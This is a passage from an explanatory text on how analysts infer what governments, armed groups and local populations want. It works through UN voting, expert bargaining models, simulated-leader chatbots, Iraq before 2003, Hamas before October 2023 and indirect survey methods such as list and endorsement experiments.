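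Carter and Stone found roughly this pattern. In their model, each country votes first, and the United States then decides whether to withhold promised aid or add to it. This lets them estimate separately how a government would like to vote, how much it responds to aid, and how credible US threats and rewards are. Poor democracies were more opposed to US positions than autocracies were, but they voted for those positions more often because US threats and rewards were more credible when aimed at democracies. Promises to reward dictators were less credible because Congress dislikes rewarding them, and threats were less credible because cutting off a dictator such as Egypt's Hosni Mubarak might have brought down a useful ally.

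In their draft *Yet another look at vote buying in the UN General Assembly*, Chiou, Hug and Høyland (2020) argue that scholars still lacked a clean way to assess this bargaining, and propose a model that allows for correlated errors. Such errors arise when something the researcher can't see, such as a secret agreement on military cooperation, affects both a country's vote and its aid. With a model that doesn't allow for them, researchers may mistake the aid for payment for the vote.

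An observer can check whether a government is posing by comparing its votes on issues the United States watches closely with its other votes. Heraty and Kilby's *Understanding Vote Switching in the UN* reviews research showing that new leaders often move towards the United States on the important votes and much less on the others. The less closely watched votes are then better evidence of what a government wants. The paper also describes a study by Morse and Coggins, who found that governments are more likely to miss a vote while attending others on the same day if the great powers disagree about it. Missing the vote lets each power imagine that the government was on its side.

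An odd vote may reflect a mistake or a lack of staff rather than strategy. Since 1954, delegations have been able to tell the UN Secretariat afterwards how they had meant to vote. On 24 December 2024, the United States voted to keep a paragraph in a resolution on the effects of nuclear war, then reported that it had meant to vote against keeping it. The Assembly took 66 decisions in two and a quarter hours that day. Brazys and Panke (2017), in *Why do states change positions in the United Nations General Assembly?*, found that states dependent on aid are more likely to vote inconsistently, but that small, poor states also often change their votes because they lack the staff to develop a position on everything.

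Votes are most useful for tracking broad changes in alignment over several years. They are a poor guide to how strongly a government wants something, because each vote counts the same however much the government cares about the issue.

### Who inside the government wants what

Forecasting a particular decision usually requires information about the people behind it. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has been developing a forecasting model since the early 1980s that uses three numbers, estimated by experts, for each person or faction with influence over a decision. The numbers represent power (how much influence they could use), position (the outcome they are pushing for), and salience (how much they care about this issue compared with others).

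Suppose a government is deciding how much autonomy to grant a province, from 0 for none to 100 for complete self-rule:

| Official | Position | Power | Salience | Weight (power × salience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army chief | 10 | 80 | 100% | 80 |
| Party chairman | 40 | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| President | 60 | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Foreign minister | 70 | 50 | 80% | 40 |

In a simple version of the model, the first forecast is the weighted median, the position with no more than half the total weight on either side. The total weight is 190, and the army chief and party chairman have 110 between them, so the forecast is 40. The president has the most power but does not get what he wants, because he is busy with other things. If his salience were above 70%, the forecast would be 60. An expert who knows every official's opinion but misjudges how much the president cares can therefore get the result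 badly wrong.

The full model then simulates bargaining. Each official works out what they could gain by challenging each of the others, given who would support whom, and those under heavy pressure move towards a stronger rival's position. The computer repeats this until further rounds would change little. In 1984 Bueno de Mesquita used the method to forecast who would lead Iran after Ayatollah Khomeini. He named two likely leaders, one of whom, Ali Khamenei, became supreme leader in 1989.

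The best-known claim for the model is that it is right about 90% of the time. The figure comes from Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst, whose *Factions and Policon* (1995) described the agency's experience with a version of the model. But Feder reported a similar success rate for the agency's ordinary analysis. He wrote that the model was more precise, predicting the exact outcome about twice as often. A rate of 90% means little unless we know how hard the questions were. Outsiders also cannot check most of the forecasts, which were classified or made for paying clients.

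*The European Union Decides* (2006), by Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman and colleagues, reports a more open test on 162 disputed issues in European Union legislation. The test used experts' estimates of positions, power and salience to compare several bargaining models' predictions with what the EU decided. A simple compromise model, close to a weighted average of the positions, predicted better than a model of Bueno de Mesquita's kind. EU governments usually look for compromise, so the result may not carry over to a cabinet in which the army chief can threaten a coup, but it suggests that much of the method's value comes from the experts' numbers. In our example, the weighted average is 38, and it increases only to about 43 if the president's salience rises to 90%.

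The model relies on the experts to supply what each official wants, but they are asked for the position the official is arguing for, which may be a bargaining pose. The CIA also relies on written judgement, including short profiles that it prepares before the US president meets a foreign leader. CSIS's *Intelligence Advantage* reviewed declassified profiles of African leaders from 1961 to 1987, along with policy memos and press reports, and concluded that analysts had understood what lay behind the leaders' attitudes. That is encouraging, though an agency decides which of its papers to release, so these profiles may not be representative.

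Expert judgement is the best choice for a specific decision in the coming months, if the experts have real access to the people involved. Asking each expert separately, before they compare notes, keeps one confident opinion from being counted several times.

### Talking to a simulated leader

A language model can answer questions in the voice of a foreign leader at any hour for very little money. According to The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, the CIA spent the previous two years developing a tool that lets its analysts talk to virtual presidents and prime ministers. The agency's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, praised how quickly and cheaply the agency had put it into use. The report gives no evidence of how often the virtual leaders answered as the real ones would.

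Whether such a model learns a leader's aims or his pose depends on its training data. In the dispute over 100 units, a weak B and a tough B both claim to be tough. Training on text teaches a model which words are likely to come next, so a model trained on B's speeches would learn to make the same claim whichever type B was. A more capable model would only make it more convincingly. The speeches could still help an observer predict B's next speech or notice that B had stopped using a familiar phrase.

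Leaked minutes, memoirs by former ministers, and records of what a leader did after earlier threats can all contain evidence of his aims. A model trained on these texts may reproduce a good historian's view of him. But when the model answers as the leader, in the first person, an analyst can't easily tell whether the answer comes from a leaked transcript or a campaign speech. Repeating the question doesn't help much either. If the simulated leader rejects an offer in 80 out of 100 conversations, that rate measures the model's consistency, not the probability that the real leader would reject the offer.

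Researchers have started to test models on governments' recorded behaviour. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (2025), Yueqing Liang and colleagues had language models vote as members of the UN Security Council on past draft resolutions, among other tasks. Most votes in the Council are in favour, so a program that always voted yes would look accurate. A model that also predicted the vetoes and abstentions would be useful to a diplomat counting votes, but this would show only that it could predict public conduct. To find out whether the model had learned a government's aims, researchers would need to compare its answers with private records it had never seen, such as newly opened archives showing what leaders told their advisers.

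Until such tests exist, analysts can use a simulated leader to suggest objections and motives they had overlooked, but they should then look for evidence of these elsewhere. The simulation's answer alone shouldn't change their probability estimates.

### Iraq before 2003

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, largely because they believed that Saddam Hussein was hiding chemical and biological weapons. Charles Duelfer, who led the search for the weapons after the invasion, published his *Comprehensive Report* in September 2004. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and had given up its biological programme by 1996.

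According to Duelfer, Saddam's main goals were to stay in power and to end the UN sanctions imposed after he invaded Kuwait. He also wanted to be able to make such weapons again once the sanctions were gone, mostly because of Iran, which he had fought from 1980 to 1988. The investigators found no written plan for this. They relied heavily on what Saddam and his aides said in captivity, and prisoners have reasons to distort the truth.

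Saddam needed different audiences to believe different things:

| Audience | What Saddam wanted it to believe | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Iraq had disarmed | Denied having weapons and cooperated when pressure grew |
| Iran | Iraq might still have chemical weapons | Avoided looking fully open or defenceless |
| His own generals | Iraq was stronger than it looked | Let many of them believe in a hidden arsenal until late 2002 |

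When Saddam Hussein told his senior commanders in December 2002 that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, many were surprised. In 2004 he told George Piro, his FBI interrogator, that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out.

Iraq's earlier conduct made the truth hard to believe. In 1991 it destroyed much of its stockpile in secret and without complete records, so inspectors could not later confirm what had happened to it. Outsiders came to assume that Iraq was hiding the weapons it could not account for. Iraq also denied until 1995 that it had ever had an offensive biological weapons programme. That August, Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, and Iraq then handed over a large store of documents. His defection became famous as proof that Iraq lied,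 but his statement to the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its weapons got far less attention.

In 2002 even an Iraqi effort to comply looked suspicious. *Saddam's Delusions* (2006), by Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray, draws on captured documents and interviews with Iraqi officials. It describes how Iraqi commanders told units to search their areas and make sure no chemical agents were left. American analysts took such orders as signs that Iraq was clearing away evidence before the inspectors arrived. A government with weapons to hide and one checking for forgotten leftovers might both have given such orders, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

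The conclusion depended heavily on which types of Iraq an analyst considered, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the analyst considers only an armed Iraq and a disarmed, open Iraq, each with a prior of 0.5. An armed Iraq would obstruct inspectors with probability 0.9, and an open one with probability 0.1. If Iraq obstructs them, the probability that it is armed rises to 0.9. Now suppose the analyst moves half of the open type's prior to a third type, which has disarmed but wants Iran to stay uncertain, and which also obstructs with probability 0.9. After the same obstruction, the probability that Iraq is armed is 0.64.

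The inspectors returned in November 2002, carried out several hundred inspections and found no stockpiles. If inspectors had a 0.4 probability of missing the weapons of an armed Iraq, this result should have lowered the first analyst's probability that Iraq was armed from 0.9 to 0.78, and the second analyst's from 0.64 to 0.42. An analyst who thought Iraq hid weapons so well that inspectors would miss them nine times out of ten would hardly have changed their estimate. The first analyst's, for example, would have fallen only from 0.9 to 0.89.

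Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied the failure for the CIA, answered critics in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006) by arguing that the error looks obvious only in hindsight. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population, and it had lied to inspectors for years. In 2002, it would have seemed far-fetched that a ruler would accept crippling sanctions and risk an invasion to hide that he had disarmed, when revealing it would have saved him. Jervis thought better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would probably not have led them to conclude that Iraq had disarmed.

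That is a good defence of the agencies' best guess but a weak defence of their confidence. The US intelligence estimate of October 2002 stated without qualification that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Some officials also doubted other parts of the case before the invasion. In the same estimate, the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the view that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. On 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion began, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived the programme, and that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger were not authentic.

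## Estimating what an armed enemy wants

Armed groups don't vote at the United Nations, and few outsiders have met their leaders. But a group that needs recruits and money has to tell people what it is fighting for, and its commanders have to explain its aims to each other. Analysts can use the resulting texts to list the group's objectives, estimate how much it cares about each one, and work out which attack it would prefer.

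### Listing the objectives

Decision analysts usually find out what people want by interviewing them. Keeney and von Winterfeldt instead used al-Qaeda's own writings and recorded statements in *Identifying and Structuring the Objectives of Terrorists* (2010). They sorted the objectives they found into three levels. Strategic objectives guide all of an organisation's decisions. Fundamental objectives are the ends it pursues in a particular kind of decision, and means objectives are steps towards those ends. To place an objective, an analyst can ask why the group wants it. If the group wants it in order to achieve another objective, it belongs below that one.

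*Listening in on terrorist plans*, a short notice of the study, reports that most of the sources dated from 1998 to 2008 and that they contained only a few strategic objectives. One was to incite Muslims to attack the enemies of Islam, for which al-Qaeda needed the support of ordinary Muslims. An attack that disgusted them was therefore a setback by al-Qaeda's own standards. Its second-in-command, Ayman al-Zawahiri, made this point in a 2005 letter urging the head of its Iraqi branch to stop filming the killing of hostages. A private letter is usually better evidence than a speech, because its author isn't trying to impress outsiders. But the US government published this one, and the Iraqi branch called it a forgery.

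*Identifying and Structuring the Objectives of the Islamic State* (Siebert, von Winterfeldt and John, 2016) applied the method to ISIL, which had seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014. The analysts used interviews and presentations by 59 experts and, separately, leaders' speeches and internet sources. A preliminary version appeared in *Multi-Method Assessment of ISIL* (Nagata, Abbas and colleagues, 2014), a collection of papers for the US military. For that version, the analysts marked every passage in the experts' transcripts that mentioned a value, goal, grievance or desired end state, and found about 270. They sorted these into the three levels, did the same with the other sources, and merged the two lists.

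They found that ISIL's leaders had four strategic objectives: to establish a caliphate in Iraq and the Levant, to control and govern it, to spread Islam and sharia law worldwide, and to restore the power and glory of Sunni Islam. Killing and frightening unbelievers was a means to these objectives. The followers wanted humanitarian, religious and personal fulfilment. Siebert later told The Week that the expert interviews hadn't revealed much, although the paper reports that the experts and the other sources gave similar objectives.

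Such lists depend on which sources the analysts choose. The 2014 version found little evidence that ISIL aimed to attack Israel. But *Comparative Analysis of Terrorists' Objectives Hierarchies* (Siebert and von Winterfeldt, 2020) includes destroying Israel among the aims that ISIL shares with al-Qaeda and Hezbollah. ISIL's aims may have changed, or the later analysis may have drawn on different statements.

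A list of objectives also isn't a utility function, because it doesn't show how much of one objective the group would give up to get more of another. The analysts in Nagata and colleagues could not estimate this trade-off, and their experts disagreed about whether ISIL cared more about holding territory or about expanding worldwide. The two aims compete, since fighters who defend a town can't attack abroad, and attacks abroad may provoke other countries to invade.

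In November 2015 ISIL killed 130 people in Paris. In *Die Ziele des Islamischen Staats*, the University of Bayreuth's press release on the study, Siebert took the attacks as a sign that ISIL's religious aims had become more important. ISIL may also have been trying to protect its territory, since France was bombing it at the time. *Exploring Terrorist Targeting Preferences* (Libicki, Chalk and Sisson, 2007) describes a similar ambiguity in al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States. Al-Qaeda might want casualties that frighten Americans into leaving the Islamic world, or economic damage that weakens the country. An analyst who knows a group's final aim still has to work out how the group expects an attack to further it.

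### Forecasting a choice without knowing the weights

Rios Insua, Rios and Banks proposed a method for this situation in *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009). It works in five steps:

1. The defender describes the decision as the enemy sees it, including the available operations and what each might achieve.
2. The defender puts a probability distribution on everything it doesn't know about the enemy, such as how much the enemy values each objective and how likely it thinks each operation is to succeed.
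3. A computer draws one value for each unknown and finds the operation that an enemy with those values would choose.
4. The computer repeats this thousands of times. The share of draws in which the enemy chooses an operation is the forecast probability of that operation.
5. The defender chooses the defence with the best expected result, given these probabilities.

Suppose an armed group is choosing between bombing a foreign capital (operation A) and seizing a border town (operation B). An analyst scores each operation from 0 to 100 on the group's two objectives:

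| | Publicity | Territory |
|---|---|---|
| Operation A | 80 | 20 |
| Operation B | 30 | 60 |

If the group puts weight w on publicity and 1 − w on territory, A is worth 80w + 20(1 − w) and B is worth 30w + 60(1 − w). The group prefers A when w is above 4/9. If the defender treats every value of w from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the probability that the group chooses A is 5/9, or about 0.56.

Suppose the group's leaders say that publicity matters more to them than territory. If the defender believes them, w is above one half and A is certain. If the defender thinks the statements have only an even chance of being informative, the probability of A is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5/9, or about 0.78.

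This calculation assumes that untrustworthy statements are uninformative, but the leaders might praise publicity to hide a plan to seize the town. If w is below one half, the group chooses A with probability 1/9. If the defender thinks the leaders are as likely to be reversing the truth as telling it, the forecast returns to 5/9. The defender therefore has to judge how often the group would lie and in which direction.

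### How a defence changes the forecast

The group may change its plan when it sees what the defender does, so the defender has to repeat the simulation for each possible defence. Suppose a guard halves an operation's chance of success, and a failed operation gains the group nothing and costs the defender nothing. A successful operation A costs the defender 10, and a successful operation B costs it 30. With every value of w equally likely, the results are:

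| Defence | Probability that the group chooses A | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 0.56 | 18.9 |
| Guard against A | 0.17 | 25.8 |
| Guard against B | 0.87 | 10.7 |

Guarding against A is worse than doing nothing, because it makes the group more likely to choose the operation that hurts the defender more. A defender that kept using the original forecast of 0.56 would wrongly expect the guard to reduce its loss to 16.1.

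Unlike an equilibrium analysis, this method doesn't require the two sides to know each other's possible aims and strategies. But if the group moves without seeing the defence, it has to guess what the defender will do, and the defender has to guess what the group expects. Each further round of guessing needs another probability distribution based on less evidence, so the analyst has to limit the number of rounds.

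### Learning the weights from experts

Treating every weight as equally likely ignores what experts know. But experts may find it easier to say which of two attacks an enemy would prefer than to say that it puts a weight of 0.6 on publicity. In *Expert Elicitation of Adversary Preferences Using Ordinal Judgments* (2013), Chen Wang and Vicki Bier ask experts only to rank possible attacks, then calculate which weights would explain the rankings.

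Suppose eight of ten experts say that the group would prefer A to B. One of Wang and Bier's two methods, probabilistic inversion, adjusts the distribution of w until it reproduces these answers. The adjusted distribution puts 80% of the probability on values above 4/9 and 20% on values below. If the analyst began with every value equally likely, the probability stays evenly spread within each of these two ranges.

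The analyst can then forecast choices that the experts never considered. Suppose the group could also carry out operation C, which scores 100 for publicity and 0 for territory. The group would choose C if w is above 0.5, A if w is between 4/9 and 0.5, and B if w is below 4/9. The adjusted distribution gives probabilities of 72% for C, 8% for A and 20% for B.

Wang and Bier's other method, Bayesian density estimation, moves the estimate only part of the way from the starting distribution to the experts' answers. If the starting distribution counts as much as ten experts, the probability that the group prefers A to B is halfway between 0.56 and 0.8, or 0.68. This method seems safer when there are few experts.

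Both methods preserve disagreement among the experts, which an analyst would lose by asking them to agree on one ranking. But the share of experts who think the enemy favours A isn't necessarily the probability that it does, especially if they all rely on the same captured document.

### Testing experts who stand in for an enemy

We can't usually ask an enemy whether the experts got its priorities right. In *Validation of Proxy Random Utility Models for Adaptive Adversaries*, John and Rosoff (2014) used two animal rights groups that practice civil disobedience as stand-ins for an enemy. For each group, a research assistant built a utility function from published writings and websites, without contacting the group. John and Rosoff then compared each function with the answers of one insider from that group.

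In the first test, the assistant and the insider each made their own list of objectives and campaigns. Four campaigns appeared on both lists, and the correlation between their utilities for these was 0.81. In the second test, the insider used the assistant's list but supplied his own weights and attitude to risk. The correlation across seven campaigns was 0.58. Both ranked the same campaign first but agreed little on the other six.

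These results are encouraging but weak. With so few campaigns, two unrelated sets of ratings would produce correlations this high about one time in ten. One insider also may not represent the views of the whole group.

Both assistants underestimated how much the groups cared about media attention. In the first test, the assistant gave it 18% of the total weight and the insider gave it 41%. Both insiders insisted that attention was an end in itself, although their groups' publications emphasised animals. John and Rosoff suspect that most politically active groups have similar aims they don't advertise. An analyst who estimates w from an armed group's publications should therefore consider whether the true weight on publicity is higher.

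### Hamas before 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, thousands of attackers led by Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza, broke through the border fence into southern Israel. They killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. In February and March 2025, the Israeli military and Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, published summaries of their own investigations into the attack.

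According to the military's summary, Israeli officers had believed that Hamas was deterred, preferred calm, and could be managed with economic benefits. Shin Bet had thought that Hamas was concentrating on stirring up violence in the West Bank. Hamas's behavior was evidence for this view. It had stayed out of Israel's fighting with Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza, in August 2022 and May 2023. It seemed to value Qatari money and the permits that let thousands of Gazans work in Israel.

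Other evidence, from the inquiries and from press reports, pointed to an attack:

| Evidence | Why officials discounted it |
|---|---|
| Israel had obtained Hamas's plan for a mass assault, which it called Jericho Wall. Shin Bet said it had received versions in 2018 and 2022. | They thought the plan was an ambition that Hamas couldn't carry out. |
| In July 2023 an intelligence analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. | A colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary, according to the New York Times. |
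| Soldiers watching the border reported fighters practising assaults near the fence. | Their superiors treated this as routine training. |
| On the night before the attack, Hamas members activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards. | They had done so before without attacking. |

None of these signs was conclusive. Armies write many plans they never use, and a group that only wanted to look dangerous might rehearse one. But the evidence that Hamas wanted calm was weak too, because a group planning a surprise attack would also avoid smaller fights. In October 2024 the New York Times described captured minutes of meetings at which Hamas's leaders had discussed avoiding such fights so that Israel would think they wanted quiet. Hamas's restraint therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1, while a group that meant to use the plan was probably more likely to rehearse it than one that did not.

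Officials also seem to have relied on their own view of what Hamas could do, but Hamas's decision depended on what it thought it could do. Suppose calm was worth 30 to Hamas, a successful assault 100 and a failed one −20. If Hamas thought an assault had a 10% chance of success, attacking was worth −8 on average, so it would stay calm. If it thought the chance was 60%, attacking was worth 52, more than calm. Hamas could therefore have valued the work permits as much as Israel believed and still have attacked.

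With these invented values, Hamas attacks if it puts its chance of success above about 42%. An analyst who thought there was a 25% chance that Hamas was this confident would have forecast a 25% chance of attack. Calm would still have been the best guess, but with so much at stake, that risk would have justified keeping more troops at the border.

The agencies were investigating themselves and published only summaries, so their account of why they dismissed the warnings may be incomplete. Important warnings are also easier to pick out after an attack. But officials had the plan, and they could have prepared for it without being sure that Hamas would use it.

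### Do analysts project their own reasoning?

Israel's mistake fits the common criticism that experts doing this kind of analysis assume the enemy thinks as they do. In an essay in Nagata and colleagues' collection, the anthropologist Scott Atran and three co-authors criticise the American strategy of making the enemy's losses from fighting too great to bear. They doubt that weighing gains against losses fully describes even what the United States cares about, and they say that its enemies clearly act on different values. They think the strategy is likely to fail against groups committed to a sacred cause, and may even backfire. They cite a 2010 study of Iranian attitudes to the country's nuclear programme, in which adding a material reward to a proposed deal made Iranians who considered the programme sacred angrier about the deal.

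Another criticism is that armed groups may not pursue political goals at all. In *What Terrorists Really Want*, Abrahms (2008) argues that many people join terrorist groups for friendship and belonging. He disputes the dominant view that terrorists attack civilians when they expect greater political gains, minus the costs, than other forms of protest would bring. If Abrahms is right, offering political concessions may do little to end the violence.

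Analysts can also make the opposite mistake and assume that an enemy wants whatever would hurt the defender most. John and Rosoff criticise models in which every loss to the defender is an equal gain to the attacker. In the ISIL study, none of the 59 experts mentioned that followers might have humanitarian aims, such as ending the war in Syria, although the study's analysts found these aims in other sources. This happened even though the experts came from the United States, the Middle East and Europe (Canna and Rieger, 2015, *Subject Matter Expert (SME) Assessment of ISIL*). The analysts suggested that people are unwilling to credit anyone they see as evil with good intentions. Recognising such aims helps to predict who will join, whether or not the aims deserve any ethical weight.

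Defenders of these methods can reply that a utility function doesn't have to reflect the analyst's values. If fighters want martyrdom or companionship, the analyst can add those objectives. If a payment would insult them, the analyst can assign a lower utility to a deal with a payment than to the same deal without one.

Sacred values are harder to include, because a weighted sum implies that enough of one objective can make up for the loss of another. But an analyst can assign a probability to a group refusing such trades. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the group choosing between A and B considers territory sacred and would choose B however much publicity A offered. If every weight is equally likely in the remaining 70% of cases, the probability that the group chooses A falls from 0.56 to 0.7 × 5/9, or about 0.39.

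This reply defends the mathematics convincingly, but in practice the analyst still has to think of the right objectives, and someone who adds a new one after every surprise can explain anything the enemy does. Analysts can reduce this risk by writing down their forecasts in advance and by using sources less likely to share their assumptions, such as defectors and people who have lived under the group's rule.

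## Estimating what a local population wants

People who live under an armed group or an authoritarian government know what they want, along with much else that an observer would like to learn. But answering honestly may put them in danger, and an interviewer usually can't protect them.

### Why people hide their views

In 1987 the economist Timur Kuran introduced the term preference falsification for publicly misrepresenting one's preferences because of perceived pressure. He distinguishes private opinion, which is what people really want, from public opinion, which is what they claim to want when others can hear. In his account, people weigh the social rewards of conforming against the resentment and humiliation of pretending. The pressure grows with the number of people who publicly take the dominant side, because they do the rewarding and punishing. Some of them are pretending too, so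 people who all dislike a government can keep each other quiet.

Kuran used this idea to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. Suppose ten families live in a village held by an armed group, and all of them want it gone. The first family would complain openly whatever the others did. The second and third would each complain if two others already had, the fourth if three had, and so on up to the tenth, which would wait for nine. Only the first family complains, so the armed group seems to have the support of the other nine. Then a fighter beats the second family's son, and that family needs only one other to have complained. It speaks up, then the third family does, then the fourth, and so on until all ten are complaining.

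Open opposition has risen from 10% to 100%, although every family wanted the group gone from the start. If every family had answered a survey honestly before the beating, the results would have revealed the hidden opposition but not how little it would take to bring it out. An observer would also have to know how many others each family was waiting to see oppose the group openly before joining them. Kuran published this theory in April 1989, seven months before the Berlin Wall fell, and argued that such surprises will keep happening.

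He also pointed out that the incentives reverse after a revolution, when people who were content under the old rulers claim to have opposed them all along. An observer who interviews residents just after a town changes hands should therefore expect many of them to flatter the new side. Lasting pressure can even change what people want. If nobody dares to criticise an institution, the next generation may support it sincerely because it has never heard the objections.

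### Three indirect methods

Survey researchers can estimate how common an opinion is without learning which respondents hold it. In a list experiment, the researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups. One group sees a list of harmless items, and the other sees the same list plus a sensitive one. Respondents say how many items they support, but not which ones.

*Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from January 2015. Russians who saw the names of three politicians said they supported 1.11 of them on average. Those who saw the same names plus Vladimir Putin's said they supported 1.92. Researchers assigned the lists at random, so the difference of 0.81 implies that 81% of respondents supported Putin. The method doesn't protect everyone, because a person who answers "none" or "all" reveals their view of every item. Researchers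 therefore try to choose items so that few people would support all or none of them.

In randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, chance hides the meaning of each answer. In one common version, respondents roll a die that the interviewer can't see. They say no if they roll a 1, say yes if they roll a 6, and otherwise answer truthfully. If 16% of residents support the foreign forces in their district, about 27.3% will say yes, since 1/6 + 4/6 × 0.16 = 0.273. The researcher works backwards from that share:

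(0.273 − 0.167) / 0.667 = 0.16

Someone who says yes can claim to have rolled a 6, but the answer still raises the probability that they are a supporter from 16% to 49%, because supporters say yes with probability 5/6 and everyone else with probability 1/6 (a likelihood ratio of 5). That may be enough to frighten people in a village full of insurgents, and some might say no even after rolling a 6. If half of those who rolled a 6 did this, the share of yes answers would fall to 19% and the estimate of support to 3.5%.

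An endorsement experiment measures support for a group without asking about it directly. Respondents rate a policy, and some of them, chosen at random, are told that the group proposed it. If the average rating on a five-point scale is 3.6 without the group's name and 3.2 with it, the 0.4 drop suggests that people dislike the group. It doesn't directly give the percentage of people who support the group. The name may also affect ratings for other reasons. For example, a resident who dislikes an armed group might rate its proposal highly because he thinks only that group could carry it out.

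### The price of secrecy

Indirect methods hide individual answers by adding noise, so they need more respondents. Suppose a researcher interviews 1,000 people, of whom 16% support the foreign forces. For the list experiment, we assume that the number of items people count has a standard deviation of 0.8 in each group of 500:

| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Direct question, answered truthfully | 1.2 |
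| Randomised response with a die | 2.1 |
| List experiment | 5.1 |

The standard error for the list experiment is √(0.8²/500 + 0.8²/500) = 0.051. It is large because people differ in how many of the harmless items they support, and because only half see the sensitive item. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 6% to 26%, compared with 14% to 18% for the direct question. To match the direct question's precision, the list experiment would need about 19,000 respondents.

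A larger sample doesn't reduce the error that lying adds to the direct question. With 1,000 respondents, the list experiment has a smaller expected error than the direct question only if lying would shift the direct result by more than about 5 percentage points. With 10,000 respondents, that threshold falls to about 1.6 points.

Researchers can reduce the noise by giving everyone two lists. Half of the respondents see the sensitive item on the first list, and the rest see it on the second. Each list gives an estimate, and averaging the two would reduce the standard error in our example to about 3.6 points if people's answers to the two lists were unrelated.

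### Afghan villages in 2011

*Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (Lyall, Imai and Blair, 2011) used endorsement experiments to study the war between the Taliban and the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), a NATO-led foreign force. In January and February 2011, Afghan interviewers questioned 2,754 men in 204 villages. The villages were in five provinces, chosen at random from the 13 with a majority of Pashtuns, the ethnic group from which the Taliban drew most of their support.

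Direct questions would have been dangerous and hard to interpret. On average, three other people were present besides the interviewer. The survey firm had also negotiated with elders, militia commanders and Taliban leaders for access to villages. Respondents therefore had reason to praise the Taliban, but they might also have praised ISAF if they thought aid depended on it.

The researchers needed policies that both sides had publicly endorsed, and found four, including prison reform and direct elections to district councils. Some men heard that a proposal came from the Taliban, some heard that it came from foreign forces, and some were not told who proposed it. A statistical model combined the men's ratings of the four policies to estimate support for each side, measured in standard deviations of the men's general attitudes towards reform.

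By this measure, 162 villages leaned towards the Taliban and 42 towards ISAF. The Taliban led by at least one standard deviation in 55 villages, and ISAF led by that much in none. The method has a weakness in this setting because a man who rejects a Taliban proposal in front of his neighbours may still worry about how it looks.

A second method can provide a partial check. *Comparing and Combining List and Endorsement Experiments* (Blair, Imai and Lyall, 2014) found that list and endorsement experiments produced similar patterns of support for ISAF among Pashtun respondents. This agreement is useful because the methods are prone to different errors. Respondents can miscount items in a list experiment, while in an endorsement experiment a group's reputation for getting things done can affect how they rate a policy it endorses. Agreement doesn't rule out errors that affect both methods, such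 as interviewing the wrong mix of people.

### Whose violence changes minds

Lyall and colleagues also asked whether either side had harmed the respondent or his family in the past year. About 37% of the men reported harm by ISAF and 33% reported harm by the Taliban. Men who reported harm by ISAF supported ISAF less and the Taliban more. Harm by the Taliban was associated with only slightly lower support for the Taliban and no increase in support for ISAF. The shift in support toward the other side was an estimated 0.42 standard deviations larger for harm by ISAF than for harm by the Taliban (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.81). The published version of the study (Lyall, Blair and Imai, 2013) reports the same asymmetry.

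They attribute this to intergroup bias. People tend to excuse harm by their own group as forced on it by circumstances, but treat harm by outsiders as proof of bad character. If this is right, an observer can't predict a village's loyalties by counting the casualties each side has caused.

But a man who already hated ISAF may also have been quicker to blame it for harm. If a Taliban bomb meant for a foreign patrol destroyed his house, he could reasonably have blamed either side. The interviewers asked about harm directly, so a man with Taliban supporters listening also had a reason not to mention what the Taliban had done to him. In its own records, ISAF blamed the Taliban for 89% of the incidents in 2010 that killed or wounded civilians, while the men interviewed divided the blame almost evenly.

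Lyall and colleagues attribute this gap partly to incomplete military records and partly to their survey question, which also covered damage to property. Still, they found no consistent relationship between recorded attacks near a village and its residents' attitudes. The study is therefore good evidence of how men who blamed either side felt, but weaker evidence of how the violence itself affected their opinions.

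A similar problem affects the results on compensation. Among men whom ISAF had harmed, those it later approached, usually with a payment, were 0.91 standard deviations less favourable to the Taliban than those it never approached. But ISAF approached only 16% of the men who reported harm, and its units were less likely to visit villages where they expected armed resistance, so the men it approached may have been easier to win over from the start.

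### The people nobody asked

The researchers interviewed only men, who are about half of the adults, because they judged it too difficult to interview women in such violent and conservative areas. If 16% of the men supported ISAF and we knew nothing about the women, support among all adults could be anywhere from 8% to 58%. The true figure is probably much closer to 16%, because husbands and wives share many experiences, but that is an assumption, not a survey result.

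Women may also have judged the two sides on different grounds, such as whether girls could go to school or whether soldiers searched their homes at night. Men can't reliably report what their wives think, since a wife may have reasons to hide her views from her husband. The survey also left out large towns and couldn't include people who had already fled. An observer who wants to know what a district's population would accept should try to reach these groups separately, for instance by having women interview women in camps for displaced people.

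### Putin's popularity and the placebo test

In *Is Putin's popularity real?* (2017), Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues estimated from list experiments in 2015 that about 80% of Russians supported Putin. Asking directly gave a result within 10 points of this, so they found little sign of lying. When they repeated the experiment in late 2020 and 2021, the list estimates were 9 to 23 points below the direct ones. Over the same period, the security services had poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny and the government had arrested him, so a natural explanation is that more Russians had become afraid to criticise Putin.

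But the researchers had also run list experiments on politicians whom Russians could criticise safely. They call these placebo experiments, after the dummy pills used in medical trials. The list method should give the same result as a direct question for these politicians, but it didn't:

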